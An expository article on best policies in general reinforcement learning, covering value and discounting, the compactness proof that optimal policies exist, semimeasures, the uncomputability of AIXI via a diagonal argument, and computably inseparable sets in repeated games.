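# Best-performing agent policies and their computable approximations

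## Policies, values and computability

A *policy* is a rule that determines which action an agent takes, whatever has happened so far. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, one policy is better than another if it collects more reward on average. The questions here are whether a best policy exists, whether a program can follow it, and, if no program can, how close one can come.

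How closely a program can approximate the best policy depends on which environments the agent must handle. If the agent faces one known environment that a program can simulate, a program can also find a policy that performs within any chosen margin of the best. If the agent must act well in every environment that a program could generate, a best policy still exists mathematically, but no program can implement it. The gap between that policy and computable ones can look small or large, depending on how it is measured.

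### Agent and environment

At each step t, the agent picks an action from a finite set, and the environment returns a *percept* from another finite set. A percept consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The *history* is the list of all actions and percepts so far, and it starts empty. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

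A policy is a function that gives an action for every finite history, or a probability for each action if the agent randomises. An *environment* is a function that gives the probability of each next percept after every history and action. A policy must be defined even for histories it would never produce, such as one that begins with an action it would not take.

Most work on reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. The general setting drops that assumption, so a door may open at step 1,000 only because the agent pressed a button at step 3. Some mistakes may also be impossible to undo. The general setting keeps the simplification that Leike calls the dualistic model, in which the agent is outside the environment and affects it only through actions. This model fits a chess program better than a machine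 whose own hardware is part of the world it acts on.

### Value

Rewards over an endless future can add up to infinity, so the theory gives each step t a non-negative discount weight γₜ, and these weights have a finite sum. The *discount tail* Γₜ is the sum of the weights from step t onwards, so Γₖ₊₁/Γ₁ is the share of the total weight that remains after k steps. Under geometric discounting, γₜ is the t-th power of a constant between 0 and 1, and this share shrinks by the same factor at every step. If the constant is 0.9, less than 1 percent remains after 44 steps. With γₜ = 1/t², an agent at step t has to look about 99t steps ahead to cover 99 percent of the remaining weight, so its horizon lengthens as t increases. For an agent with a finite lifetime, the weight is zero on every step after the last.

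The *value* of a policy π in an environment ν after a history h is the expected discounted reward from that point on, divided by the discount tail so that it lies between 0 and 1. If t is the step about to begin and a is the action that π takes after h, then

V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) · Σₑ ν(e | h, a) · [γₜ · r + Γₜ₊₁ · V(π, ν, hae)]

The sum runs over all possible next percepts e, r is the reward contained in e, and hae is the history h extended by the action a and the percept e. The formula adds each percept's immediate reward to the value of continuing from there, then averages the results by probability. A policy is *best* in ν, or "optimal" in the literature, if after every history its value equals the highest that any policy achieves. Under the assumptions made so far (finite sets of actions and percepts, bounded rewards, weights with a finite sum), every environment has at least one best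 policy.

The "perilous" environment from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) illustrates the formula. The agent has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of ½. The risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability ½, and otherwise the interaction ends before any reward arrives. (The original rewards are 1 and 2; halving them keeps values between 0 and 1.) The weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so at every step half of the remaining weight falls on the present reward and half on all later rewards.

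Under the policy that always plays safe, the agent's situation is the same after every history, so the policy's value is a single number v. The formula becomes v = ½ · ½ + ½ · v, which gives v = ½. For the policy that always takes the risk, the survival factor ½ multiplies the whole bracket, so v = ½ · (½ · 1 + ½ · v), which gives v = ⅓. Taking the risk once and playing safe afterwards has value ½ · (½ + ¼) = ⅜. The best policy is to play safe forever, and its value is ½.

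### Known and unknown environments

That calculation used the environment's probabilities. When these are known, finding the best policy is a *planning* problem, and the only obstacle is the amount of computation. Leike separates planning from the harder problem in which the agent does not know which environment it is in and has to find out while acting.

In the harder problem, "best" needs a fuller definition, because there may be no policy that is best in every environment. Suppose that in one environment, pressing left at the first step brings reward 1 forever and pressing right brings reward 0 forever, while in another the rewards are reversed. The best policy in each environment is then the worst possible policy in the other. Learning which environment it is in does not help the agent, because its first action has already fixed all later rewards.

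The usual solution is to weight the environments. If the first has weight 0.7 and the second 0.3, a policy that begins with left scores 0.7 on average and one that begins with right scores 0.3, so left is the best first move *relative to those weights*. The weighted average of the two environments can itself be treated as an environment, called a *mixture*, and we can look for the policy that is best in it. The mixture also accounts for learning, because after a history h, Bayes' rule changes the weight of each environment ν from w(ν) to w(ν) · ν(h)/ξ(h). Here ν(h) is the probability that ν produces the percepts in h if the agent takes the actions in h, and ξ(h) is the same probability under the mixture. The value of a policy in the mixture is the average of its values in the separate environments under the updated weights. A policy that is best in the mixture gives up reward now to gain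 information only when the weights make that worthwhile.

The remaining choice is which environments to put into the mixture. The theory of universal agents uses a very wide class, roughly all environments that a program can generate. Defining this class precisely requires some computability theory.

### What a program can compute

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a program. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the monotone machine, which is the type relevant here. It has a one-way, read-only input tape, a one-way, write-only output tape, a working tape that it can use freely, and a finite set of internal states that determine what it does next. It cannot change output it has already written. A *universal* machine can simulate every other machine when given a suitable program as input.

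The *halting problem* is to decide, for any given program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it in all cases. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops, since a program that has run for a million steps may still stop later.

Because of such obstacles, mathematicians grade quantities by how well a program can get at them. A real number or a real-valued function is *computable* if some program always halts with the answer, to any precision requested. The probability that a fair coin spells out a particular string of n bits is 2⁻ⁿ, and any computer can work that out. (For real-valued functions *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) prefers the word "estimable", on the ground that "computable" is ambiguous.)

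A quantity is *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce a rising sequence of numbers that converges to it, even if there is no way to bound the remaining error. The classic example is Solomonoff's prior, named after Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of universal prediction in the 1960s. It gives each string x the probability that a universal monotone machine, given coin flips as input, writes something that begins with x. One can approximate this probability by running all programs in parallel and keeping a total. Each time the machine has written x after reading some n bits of input, the total increases by 2⁻ⁿ, the probability that the coin flips produce exactly those bits. The total never decreases, but one can never rule out that a program still running will add to it.

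The third grade of computability does not require a program's guesses to approach the value from one side. A quantity is *limit computable* if the successive guesses converge to it, even if nothing signals that they have converged. For example, under Solomonoff's prior, the probability that y comes next after the string x is the prior of xy divided by the prior of x. The estimates of both priors rise as the computation continues, so their quotient may rise and fall repeatedly before it settles. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this conditional probability is limit computable but not lower semicomputable.

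The same grades of computability apply to policies. A policy is computable if some program takes any history and halts with the policy's action. It is limit-computable if some program, given any history, outputs a series of guesses that converges to that action. Because there are finitely many actions, this means the program eventually stops changing its guess, though there is no general way to tell when it has.

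Logicians write Δ⁰₁, Σ⁰₁ and Δ⁰₂ for the three grades, which are the lowest levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. Limit computability is the highest level that an ordinary program can approach; anything beyond it requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. Leike and Hutter argue that a model of a perfect agent must be at least limit computable if it is to guide practical research. They propose this as a criterion and do not derive it. The criterion is lenient, since a program that converges may give wrong answers for longer than anyone could wait.

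### The universal mixture and AIXI

The *universal mixture* ξ is the weighted average of all lower semicomputable environments:

ξ(h) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(h)

Every weight w(ν) is positive, and the weights sum to at most 1. The usual choice is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints ν's index in a list of all these environments. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The length of the shortest program depends on which universal machine runs it, so each machine gives its own universal mixture, and other choices of weights give more.

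The class contains some odd members. A program that generates percepts may at some point go on calculating for ever and never write the next one. The probabilities of the possible next percepts then sum to less than 1, and the environment is a *semimeasure*. For every history and action it satisfies only

Σₑ ν(e | h, a) ≤ 1

In the perilous environment above, for example, only one percept is possible after the risky action. It has probability ½, and the remaining ½ is not assigned to any percept.

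Wyeth and Hutter explain that the class cannot be limited to environments whose probabilities sum to exactly 1. No algorithm can tell which programs define full probabilities, so a program that lists the members of the class has to list both kinds. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a paper on the prediction problem without actions, adds a second reason. One probability assignment dominates another if it always gives at least some fixed positive fraction of the other's probability, as a mixture does for each of its components. According to the paper, an assignment that dominates all computable ones cannot itself be computable, so a mixture of the computable ones falls outside their class. The wider class of lower semicomputable semimeasures does contain the mixture of all its members.

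The value formula treats the missing probability as a chance of receiving reward 0 from then on, which amounts to a chance of death. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, regard semimeasures mainly as a technical device and hold that it makes no difference whether one speaks of the agent dying or of the environment ending. That is right as long as the formula stays the same, but a different formula can reverse the ranking of policies. Solomonoff normalisation, a well-known proposal, scales the available probabilities up until they sum to 1. In the perilous environment, the risky action would then give reward 1 with certainty, so always taking the risk would have value 1, compared with ½ for playing safe.

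Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. They suggest that it could equally represent ignorance about how the history continues. On that reading, if 0 is a possible reward, the value formula gives the most pessimistic assessment, which is the lowest expected reward over all ways of distributing the missing probability among possible continuations.

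An older definition of value, which Marcus Hutter used in his 2005 book on universal agents, counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. Leike and Hutter found that this can favour a much worse action. In their counterexample, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while the other gives a tiny reward once and nothing afterwards, but the interaction continues. The older definition assigns the first action a value of 0 and so favours the second, whereas the recursive formula counts the reward of 1 and favours the first.

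In 2000, Hutter gave the name *AIXI* to a policy that is best in a universal mixture. It is defined exactly, but no program computes it. The name covers more than one policy, because AIXI may take either action when two tie for the highest value, and because a different universal machine gives a different mixture and possibly a different best policy.

The universal mixture also supplies a yardstick for other policies. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The *Legg–Hutter score* of a policy π turns this into a number, the weighted average of its values measured from the empty history:

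Υ(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) · V(π, ν, empty history)

The score is the value of π in the universal mixture at the start, because averaging the values gives the same result as taking the value in the averaged environment. Leike notes that Legg and Hutter's original version admitted only computable environments with full probabilities and did not discount explicitly. The score lies strictly between 0 and 1 because one environment gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does, another gives a reward of 0 whatever it does, and both have positive weight. If the score and AIXI use the same weights, AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, so a high score is not independent evidence that AIXI acts well.

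### Two senses of near-best

Even if no program can be the best policy, a program might still come close. Let ε be the loss we are willing to accept, say 0.001. A policy is *ε-optimal from the start* if its value at the empty history is within ε of the best achievable value. It is *ε-optimal at every history* if its value at each history is within ε of the best achievable value there, including at histories the policy would never produce.

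The two can differ greatly, even in the perilous environment. Suppose a policy plays safe for ten steps and takes the risk at every step after that. Only 1/1,024 of the discount weight is left after the tenth step, and on that remainder the policy earns ⅓ where it could have earned ½. Its loss measured from the start is therefore 1/6,144, or about 0.00016, which is well within the margin. But the loss is ⅙ when measured from step eleven, more than a hundred times the margin, and it stays at ⅙ for as long as the interaction lasts.

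Exactly optimal policies do not deteriorate in this way. Leike points out that a policy with the highest achievable value at the start also takes optimal actions after every history it can reach. It can still fail after histories it cannot reach. Suppose a policy plays safe unless the history already contains a risky action, in which case it keeps taking risks. It loses no value when run from the start, because it never takes the first risk. If it takes over from another policy that took one risk and survived, it loses ⅙.

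It matters which sense of ε-optimality a theorem uses. The Legg–Hutter score is a value at the empty history, so it reflects only losses of the first kind. With the weights of the perilous environment, everything after the tenth step cannot change the score by as much as a thousandth. A program can therefore be ε-optimal from the start by acting well for a limited number of steps, but to be ε-optimal at every history it must act well after infinitely many histories, including arbitrarily long ones.

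## When a best policy exists

An agent that lives for only three steps, with two actions and two percepts, may have to act after 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 different histories. This allows 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, policies, and because that number is finite, at least one policy has the highest value. An agent that lives forever has infinitely many policies, and an infinite set of values need not contain a highest one. For example, the numbers ½, ⅔, ¾, ⅘ and so on get arbitrarily close to 1, but none of them is the largest.

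### The existence theorem

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that a best policy exists when the sets of actions and percepts are finite, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount weights have a finite sum. They show that the space of policies is compact and that value is a continuous function on it, and any continuous function on a compact space attains its maximum.

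Lattimore and Hutter define the distance between two policies as e⁻ᵀ, where T is the first step at which the policies choose differently after some history, and as 0 if they are identical. Two policies that agree for a thousand steps are therefore very close, however much they differ afterwards.

A space of this kind is *compact* if every infinite sequence of points has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. The space of policies is compact. In any infinite sequence of policies, some infinite group takes the same action at step 1, because only finitely many actions are possible. At step 2, a policy needs one action for each of finitely many histories, so an infinite group within the first agrees on all of those actions too. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The shared choices together give an action for every finite history, so they form a policy, and picking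 a later member of the sequence from each successive group gives a subsequence that converges to it. This argument gives no procedure for finding the limit, because it is impossible to tell from a finite part of the sequence which choices infinitely many of its members share.

For continuity, write V(π) for the value of π at the empty history, and suppose that π and π′ agree for the first k steps. They then have the same expected rewards at steps 1 to k. What each of them earns later lies between 0 and the remaining share of the discount weight, so

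|V(π) − V(π′)| ≤ Γₖ₊₁/Γ₁

The right-hand side shrinks to 0 as k grows, because the weights have a finite sum. The bound does not depend on the policies, so the same bound holds for every pair.

Let S be the smallest number that no policy's value exceeds. For each n, some policy πₙ has a value above S − 1/n. By compactness, a subsequence of these policies converges to a policy π*. By continuity, their values converge to V(π*), so V(π*) = S.

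This makes π* best from the start, but a best policy must also do as well as possible after histories it would never produce. The same argument, applied at a history h, gives a highest achievable value V*(h) there. Consider the policy that always takes an action with the highest expected total of immediate reward and best continuation value, each with its discount weight. Since there are finitely many actions, such an action always exists. After following this rule for k steps from step t, the agent can have lost at most the share of value still open, which is Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ. That is true for every k, so the loss is zero. (If the agent has a finite lifetime and no weight remains, any action will do.)

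The proof also works for semimeasures. Missing probability counts as reward 0, so later rewards still lie between 0 and the remaining weight. The universal mixture therefore has a best policy, so AIXI exists. Randomising cannot improve on this policy, because the value of a random choice is an average of the values of the actions it mixes.

The best policy need not be unique. If we lower the reward for playing safe in the perilous environment from ½ to ⅓, both actions have value ⅓ at every step, so every policy is best. Best policies have equal values but can lead to very different outcomes. An agent that always takes the risk has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten steps, while one that always plays safe survives forever.

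### The stopping problem

Lattimore and Hutter also describe an environment in which the role of discounting is easy to see. At each step the agent either waits, which pays nothing, or stops, which pays a single reward and nothing afterwards. If it stops after t steps of waiting, the reward is (t+1)/(t+2). With discount factor γ, that policy earns γᵗ · (t+1)/(t+2). (Dividing by the total weight, as the definition of value requires, multiplies every figure by 1 − γ and leaves the ranking unchanged.)

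| Steps waited before stopping | Reward | Discounted reward, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.6075 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 0.583 |
| 4 | 5/6 | 0.547 |

After t steps, waiting one more step is worthwhile as long as t + 2 is less than 1/√(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 this limit is about 3.16, so it is best to stop after two steps. For γ = 0.99 the limit is exactly 10, and stopping after eight or nine steps is equally good. For γ = 0.9999 the best stopping times are 98 and 99 steps. As γ approaches 1, the best stopping time increases without bound.

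Without discounting, there is no best policy. Stopping after t + 1 steps always earns more than stopping after t, and never stopping earns 0. The proof fails because value is not a continuous function of the policy. For the first t steps, a policy that stops after t steps acts the same as one that never stops, so the distance between the two shrinks to 0 as t grows. But the value of stopping after t steps approaches 1, not the 0 earned by never stopping.

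An agent can still do almost as well as possible here. If it stops after 999 steps, it earns 1000/1001, which is within 0.001 of the upper limit. In other undiscounted problems, no policy can do almost as well as possible. Suppose an agent that stops after t steps receives a reward of 1 on each of the next t steps. Its total is t, which has no upper limit, so for any policy and any margin, some other policy does better by at least that margin.

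### One bound for all policies

Some researchers prefer to drop discount weights and keep the total reward finite by restricting the environments instead. Lattimore and Hutter call this approach elegant, but note that it removes an explicit way to adjust how far ahead the agent looks. To guarantee a best policy, the restriction must also do more than keep the total reward finite, because the stopping problem has no best policy even though its total reward never exceeds 1.

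*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), an earlier preprint, proposes a condition that is too weak to guarantee a best policy. It requires that, for each policy separately, the expected reward after step t shrinks to 0 as t grows. The undiscounted stopping problem meets this condition, because a policy earns nothing after it stops and nothing at all if it never stops. But that problem has no best policy, so the preprint's theorem is false as stated. The gap is in the proof's continuity step, which takes the limit for one fixed policy, although the policy being compared changes as the distance between policies shrinks.

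The later manuscript, published as a journal article in 2014, corrects this. It requires the highest expected future reward over *all* policies to shrink to 0. The undiscounted stopping problem does not meet this condition, because at every step some policy has waited so far and will go on to earn almost 1. If the discount weights have a finite sum, every environment meets it, since no policy can earn more than the remaining weight. The theorem therefore still holds for summable weights, which is the version needed for universal agents.

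These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, Lee and Ryu (2025) consider Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions and no discounting. They connect this setting with the training of language models, where a single reward often comes at the end. They cite a textbook theorem that a best policy always exists in this setting if all values are finite. Continuity can still fail, as one of their examples shows. An agent in a certain state can stay there for a total reward of 0 or leave for a total of −1. If it leaves with any fixed positive probability at each step, it will eventually leave, so its value is −1. The value jumps to 0 when that probability reaches 0, but a best policy still exists, which is to stay. The theorem doesn't cover the stopping problem, which has infinitely many states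 because its reward depends on how long the agent has waited.

### Discount weights that move with the agent

The existence theorem assumes that the weight of each step stays fixed. Many planning programs instead look a fixed number of steps ahead from the current step. Suppose an agent in the stopping problem counts only the present reward and the next one. At step 1 it can have ½ now or ⅔ at the next step, so it waits. At step 2 it can have ⅔ now or ¾ at the next, so it waits again. It always plans to stop one step later and earns nothing, although each plan is best by its current weights.

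Lattimore and Hutter show that a discounting scheme avoids such changes of plan in every environment exactly when, at each step, the agent's weights for the remaining steps are proportional to the weights it gave them at the start. The definition of value used here meets this condition because it only rescales a fixed list of weights. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, geometric discounting is the only scheme that meets it.

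An agent that knows its preferences will shift can treat its later selves as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter again use the compactness of the policy space to prove that this game has an equilibrium, a policy from which no single self gains by departing. Being an equilibrium is a weaker condition than being a best policy, and a game may have several equilibria of unequal quality. The agent that looks one step beyond the present has two equilibria. In one it stops at odd-numbered steps and earns ½, and in the other it stops at even-numbered steps and earns ⅔.

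### Unbounded utility

Bounded rewards keep expected values finite. Without a bound, if an agent considers every computable environment, the expected utility of every policy can be infinite or undefined, as de Blanc showed in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009). The agent may then be unable to compare policies.

In his setting, utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of percepts. The prior gives positive probability to every computable deterministic environment, and a program can compute a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's description. The utility function is unbounded. For some finite openings of the percept sequence, a program can compute a minimum utility that holds whatever percepts follow, and these minimum utilities have no upper limit.

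The proof builds environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. For any requested utility, a program can test all possible openings in parallel until it finds one that guarantees at least that much. In a list of all programs, each program that prints a number has a corresponding environment that runs it, takes the number as a target, and then shows the agent percepts with at least that much utility, whatever the agent does. The largest target B(n) from the first n programs exceeds any given computable function of n infinitely often, for much the same reason that no program solves the halting problem.

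The lower bound on the probability of these environments is computable, and so is its reciprocal. B therefore exceeds the reciprocal infinitely often. Each time it does, an environment's utility multiplied by its probability is at least 1. The sum that defines expected utility contains infinitely many of these terms, so it cannot converge to a finite number. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expectation is undefined.

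Experience does not solve the problem, because after any finite history some environments of this kind still fit everything the agent has seen. Discounting does not solve it either, because if rewards can be arbitrarily large whole numbers, the first reward alone is enough to make the expectation diverge.

De Blanc considers several ways to avoid this problem. One could use a smaller class of environments or let utility depend on something other than percepts. The result would then no longer apply, but expected utilities might still fail to converge. One could also choose an uncomputable utility function. For instance, if the utility of a percept sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, utility is unbounded, but every policy has a finite expected utility. The simplest remedy is to bound the utility function, which guarantees convergence. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability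 Distributions* (2007) proves that, in a related setting, the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

### Infinitely many actions

With infinitely many actions, there may be no best policy even for a single step. If the actions are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and action n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n, then every action is worse than the next. The compactness argument fails because an infinite set of policies need not contain infinitely many that share a first action. Since rewards are bounded and discounted, there are still policies within any chosen margin of the upper limit. Lattimore and Hutter expect some of their results to hold in this weaker form, with a small error term.

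An infinite set of percepts is less of a problem. If the set is countable and the agent still has finitely many actions, the agent can take an action with the highest expected total after each history, and the step-by-step argument shows that the resulting policy is best. This holds even though the infinitely many histories at step 2 make the policy space non-compact under the distance above.

Many control problems have a continuous range of actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. Whether compactness and continuity hold then depends on the problem. Suppose an agent may choose any number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its reward. There is no best choice, because the endpoint 1 is missing. Adding both endpoints makes the set of actions compact, but if the reward at 1 is 0, there is still no best choice, because the reward is discontinuous there.

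An *upper semicontinuous* function can jump up at a point, relative to the values around it, but not down, and it still attains its maximum on a compact set. *Compactly Restrictable Metric Policy Optimization Problems* (2022) uses this property for deterministic systems whose states and actions form metric spaces (spaces with a notion of distance). Under its conditions, the highest achievable value is bounded and upper semicontinuous in the state, and some policy attains it.

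When outcomes are random, their probabilities must also respond smoothly to the action. *Continuous-time Markov decision processes with exponential utility* (2016) gives two sets of conditions under which a deterministic policy is best. Both require a compact set of actions. In the first, the transition rates must vary continuously with the state and action together, but this is tested only on continuous functions. In the second, the rates need to vary continuously only with the action, but this is tested on discontinuous functions as well.

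An agent that sees only part of its surroundings has to act on its *belief*, the probability distribution over hidden states given its history. A further condition is then that a small change in the agent's action should not make its next belief jump. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, review conditions that ensure this and lead to existence results for best policies. One version lets the hidden state follow any weakly continuous law but requires observations noisy enough that a small change in the state changes the probabilities of all observations only slightly. Adding noise with a smooth density to a continuous signal achieves this.

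### Utility functions over whole histories

A discounted sum of rewards cannot express every preference, such as a preference between a steady stream of rewards and a volatile one with the same discounted total. Wyeth and Hutter therefore let the agent assign a utility to each complete history, including those that end after finitely many steps, and maximise expected utility.

Their condition for a best policy is that the utility function be continuous. This means that for every infinite history, the supremum and infimum of the utilities of all possible continuations of its first n steps both converge to the utility of the history itself as n grows. The distant future must therefore matter less and less. A discounted sum of bounded rewards meets this requirement, because after n steps the rest of the history can change the sum by at most Γₙ₊₁. The compactness argument of Lattimore and Hutter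 extends to any continuous utility function and shows that a best policy exists in the universal mixture, whether or not a program can compute the utility.

If the sets of actions and percepts are finite, continuity also rules out de Blanc's divergence. The space of histories is compact for the same reason as the space of policies, and a continuous function on a compact space is bounded. An unbounded utility function must therefore be discontinuous somewhere. For example, utility could equal the number of steps before the agent first sees a red light, or 0 if it never sees one.

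Wyeth and Hutter show what can go wrong without continuity by using the undiscounted stopping problem with all rewards moved one step later, so that stopping at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t. The utility function is not continuous at the history in which the agent waits forever, because that history has utility 0, but a utility close to 1 is still possible after any number of steps of waiting.

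Continuity is also sufficient but not necessary for a best policy to exist. Suppose that utility is 1 if the agent presses a button infinitely often and 0 otherwise. After any finite history, both utilities are still possible, so the utility function is discontinuous everywhere. Yet pressing the button at every step is a best policy.

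## Why no program can be the best policy

The existence theorem does not show how to find a best policy, and no procedure can find one for the universal mixture. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines the mixture. They use a diagonal argument, taking any program that supposedly computes AIXI and using it to build an environment where its policy cannot be best.

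### The diagonal argument

Suppose a program p computes a policy that is best in the universal mixture ξ. Suppose also that the agent has at least two actions and that future rewards always carry some discount weight. Let μ be an environment that gives reward 0 as long as every action so far is the one p would take, and reward 1 forever from the first step at which the agent does anything else. The agent observes only its rewards.

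This environment is computable, because a program can run p on each earlier part of the history and compare the result with what the agent did. It therefore belongs to the class of environments in ξ and has a positive weight w(μ).

Let hₜ be the history after p has acted in μ for t steps, which consists of p's own actions and t rewards of 0. Since μ is deterministic, μ(hₜ) = 1. By Bayes' rule, the weight of μ after hₜ is w(μ)/ξ(hₜ). This is never less than w(μ), because ξ(hₜ) is at most 1. If the agent now deviates from p, it earns 1 at every step in μ. Even if every other environment in the mixture then pays nothing, the value of deviating satisfies

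V(deviate, ξ, hₜ) ≥ w(μ)/ξ(hₜ) ≥ w(μ)

The value of continuing to follow p falls to 0. This follows from a theorem in Hutter's 2005 book, known as *on-policy value convergence*. Suppose a policy π acts in an environment μ that has positive weight in ξ and whose probabilities sum to 1. Then, with probability 1,

V(π, ξ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

In other words, the agent's estimate of what its own policy will earn becomes accurate. The theorem applies only to the policy the agent is following, and the agent's estimates for actions it never tries can stay wrong forever.

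For a deterministic environment such as μ, the theorem has a short proof. As t grows, ξ(hₜ) never rises, because a history is never more probable than its own beginning. It also never falls below w(μ), because μ alone contributes that much. It therefore converges to a limit c ≥ w(μ). After hₜ, the mixture assigns a probability of at least c/ξ(hₜ) to an endless run of further zeros. The value of continuing with p is therefore at most 1 − c/ξ(hₜ), which converges to 0.

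So after some history hₜ, following p is worth less than w(μ), while deviating is worth at least w(μ). This means p is not the best policy after that history, which contradicts the assumption.

In the environment built from p, AIXI departs from p's policy after finitely many steps and receives reward 1 from then on. AIXI would receive nothing in an environment that gives reward 0 for as long as the agent acts like AIXI, but by the same argument that environment cannot be in the class, so it has no weight in the mixture.

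### How long a program can avoid a mistake

The same reasoning limits how long p can go without a mistake. Suppose w(μ) is 1/1,000 and the discount factor is 0.9. If p is best, its expected value must be at least 0.001 after every hₜ, since deviating would give that much. Rewards more than 73 steps away carry less than 0.0005 of the remaining discount weight, so the mixture must give a probability of at least 0.0005 to a non-zero reward within the next 73 steps. Each time 73 steps pass with only zero rewards, ξ(hₜ) is multiplied by at most 0.9995. After 13,813 such rounds, or about a million steps, it would be below 1/1,000, which is impossible. So p must take an action that is not best within those million steps.

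The limit is later when w(μ) is smaller. Describing μ takes p plus a fixed number of bits, so if p is longer, μ can have a smaller weight and the program can make its first mistake later. The theorem therefore allows a long program to act exactly as AIXI does for a very long time.

### What the proof depends on

The proof published in 2015 has an indexing slip: it computes the updated weight of μ from a history that already includes step t, where the agent deviates. The journal version, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017), corrects this by using the history before step t. The 2015 paper also uses Hutter's older definition of value, which ignores rewards in histories that end, but this does not affect the conclusion. The older value of following p is never higher than the recursive value, so it also falls to 0, and deviating is still worth at least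 w(μ) because μ never ends.

The proof requires only that the mixture give μ positive weight. A mixture of only those computable environments whose probabilities sum to 1 also contains μ, so no computable policy is best in it either. Missing probability is therefore not what makes AIXI uncomputable. The argument can be avoided only if the class excludes every environment that can run the agent's own program. A limit on computing time could do this, since μ needs at least as much time as p.

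A program that randomises cannot be the best policy either. Suppose a program computes the probability of each action, and the resulting policy is best. Every action with positive probability must then be a best action. With two actions, at least one has probability at least ½, so a program can refine its estimates until some action's probability is guaranteed to be above ¼, and take that action. This would be a deterministic, computable best policy, which the diagonal argument rules out.

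### The highest Legg–Hutter score

Leike and Hutter conclude that no computable policy reaches the highest Legg–Hutter score, because AIXI has that score and is not computable. Their argument needs one more step to rule out other policies with the same score. A policy that acts badly only after histories it never produces can match AIXI's score, and such a policy might be computable even though AIXI is not.

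The diagonal argument rules this out too, because it uses only histories that p can reach. Each hₜ arises when p acts in μ, and its probability in the mixture is at least w(μ). To achieve the highest score, p must take a best action after every hₜ, but it does not. The score it loses may be tiny, and computable policies can come arbitrarily close to the maximum.

No computable policy has the *lowest* possible score either. This follows from reversing the rewards in μ, so that the agent receives 1 while it follows p and 0 after any deviation. The value of following p then rises to 1, while the value of deviating stays at or below 1 − w(μ), so some other policy scores lower than p.

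### Ties in a known environment

In the diagonal argument, the agent does not know which environment it is in. If it did know, and a program could simulate that environment, then a program with enough computation could find a nearly best policy. But finding an exactly best policy may be impossible even with unlimited computation, because a program cannot always tell whether two actions have the same value.

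Suppose a program can compute the values of two actions to any precision. If the values are 0.5 and 0.5001, it can determine which is higher once its error is below 0.00005. If both are exactly 0.5, the program can never rule out a difference too small for its current precision to detect. In general, no program can decide whether two computable numbers are equal.

How an agent breaks ties between equally good actions can affect whether its policy is computable. Leike and Hutter write that the choice does not matter, which is true of the policy's value. In one of the environments in their journal paper, one action leads to reward 1 forever, and the alternative does so only if every search in an infinite list succeeds. Computing a policy that prefers the alternative in a tie requires determining whether all the searches succeed, which is harder than the halting problem. A policy that never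 takes the alternative is just as good, and a one-line program can compute it.

An undetectable tie is therefore harmless if one action is sure to be among the best. To rule out every computable best policy, an environment needs infinitely many choices in which either action might be better.

### Inseparable sets

Computability theory supplies such choices. Number all programs, and run each program n with n as its input. Let H₀ be the set of numbers n for which program n halts with output 0, and H₁ the set for which it halts with any other output. If program n never halts, n belongs to neither set.

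Two sets of numbers with no members in common are *recursively inseparable* if no program that always halts gives one answer for every member of the first set and a different answer for every member of the second. Such a program could give any answer for numbers in neither set.

H₀ and H₁ are recursively inseparable, which means that no program can halt on every input with output 0 or 1, and output 1 on every member of H₀ and 0 on every member of H₁. Suppose such a program existed, and let k be its own number. If it outputs 0 on input k, then k is in H₀, so it should have output 1. If it outputs 1, then k is in H₁, so it should have output 0.

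Game theorists have used sets like these to construct computable environments in which best policies exist but none is computable. In a repeated game, an opponent who follows a computable strategy is a computable environment for the other player. The opponent's moves are observations and the player's payoffs are rewards. A *best response* is a policy that is best against this opponent.

*Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knoblauch, 1994) shows that there is a computable strategy that has a best response, but no program can play one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) extends the result to almost all two-player games. The opponent in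 this second paper gives the player an endless series of tests, with ordinary rounds in between. In test n, the player must make one particular move if n is in H₀ and a different one if n is in H₁. If program n never halts, either move passes.

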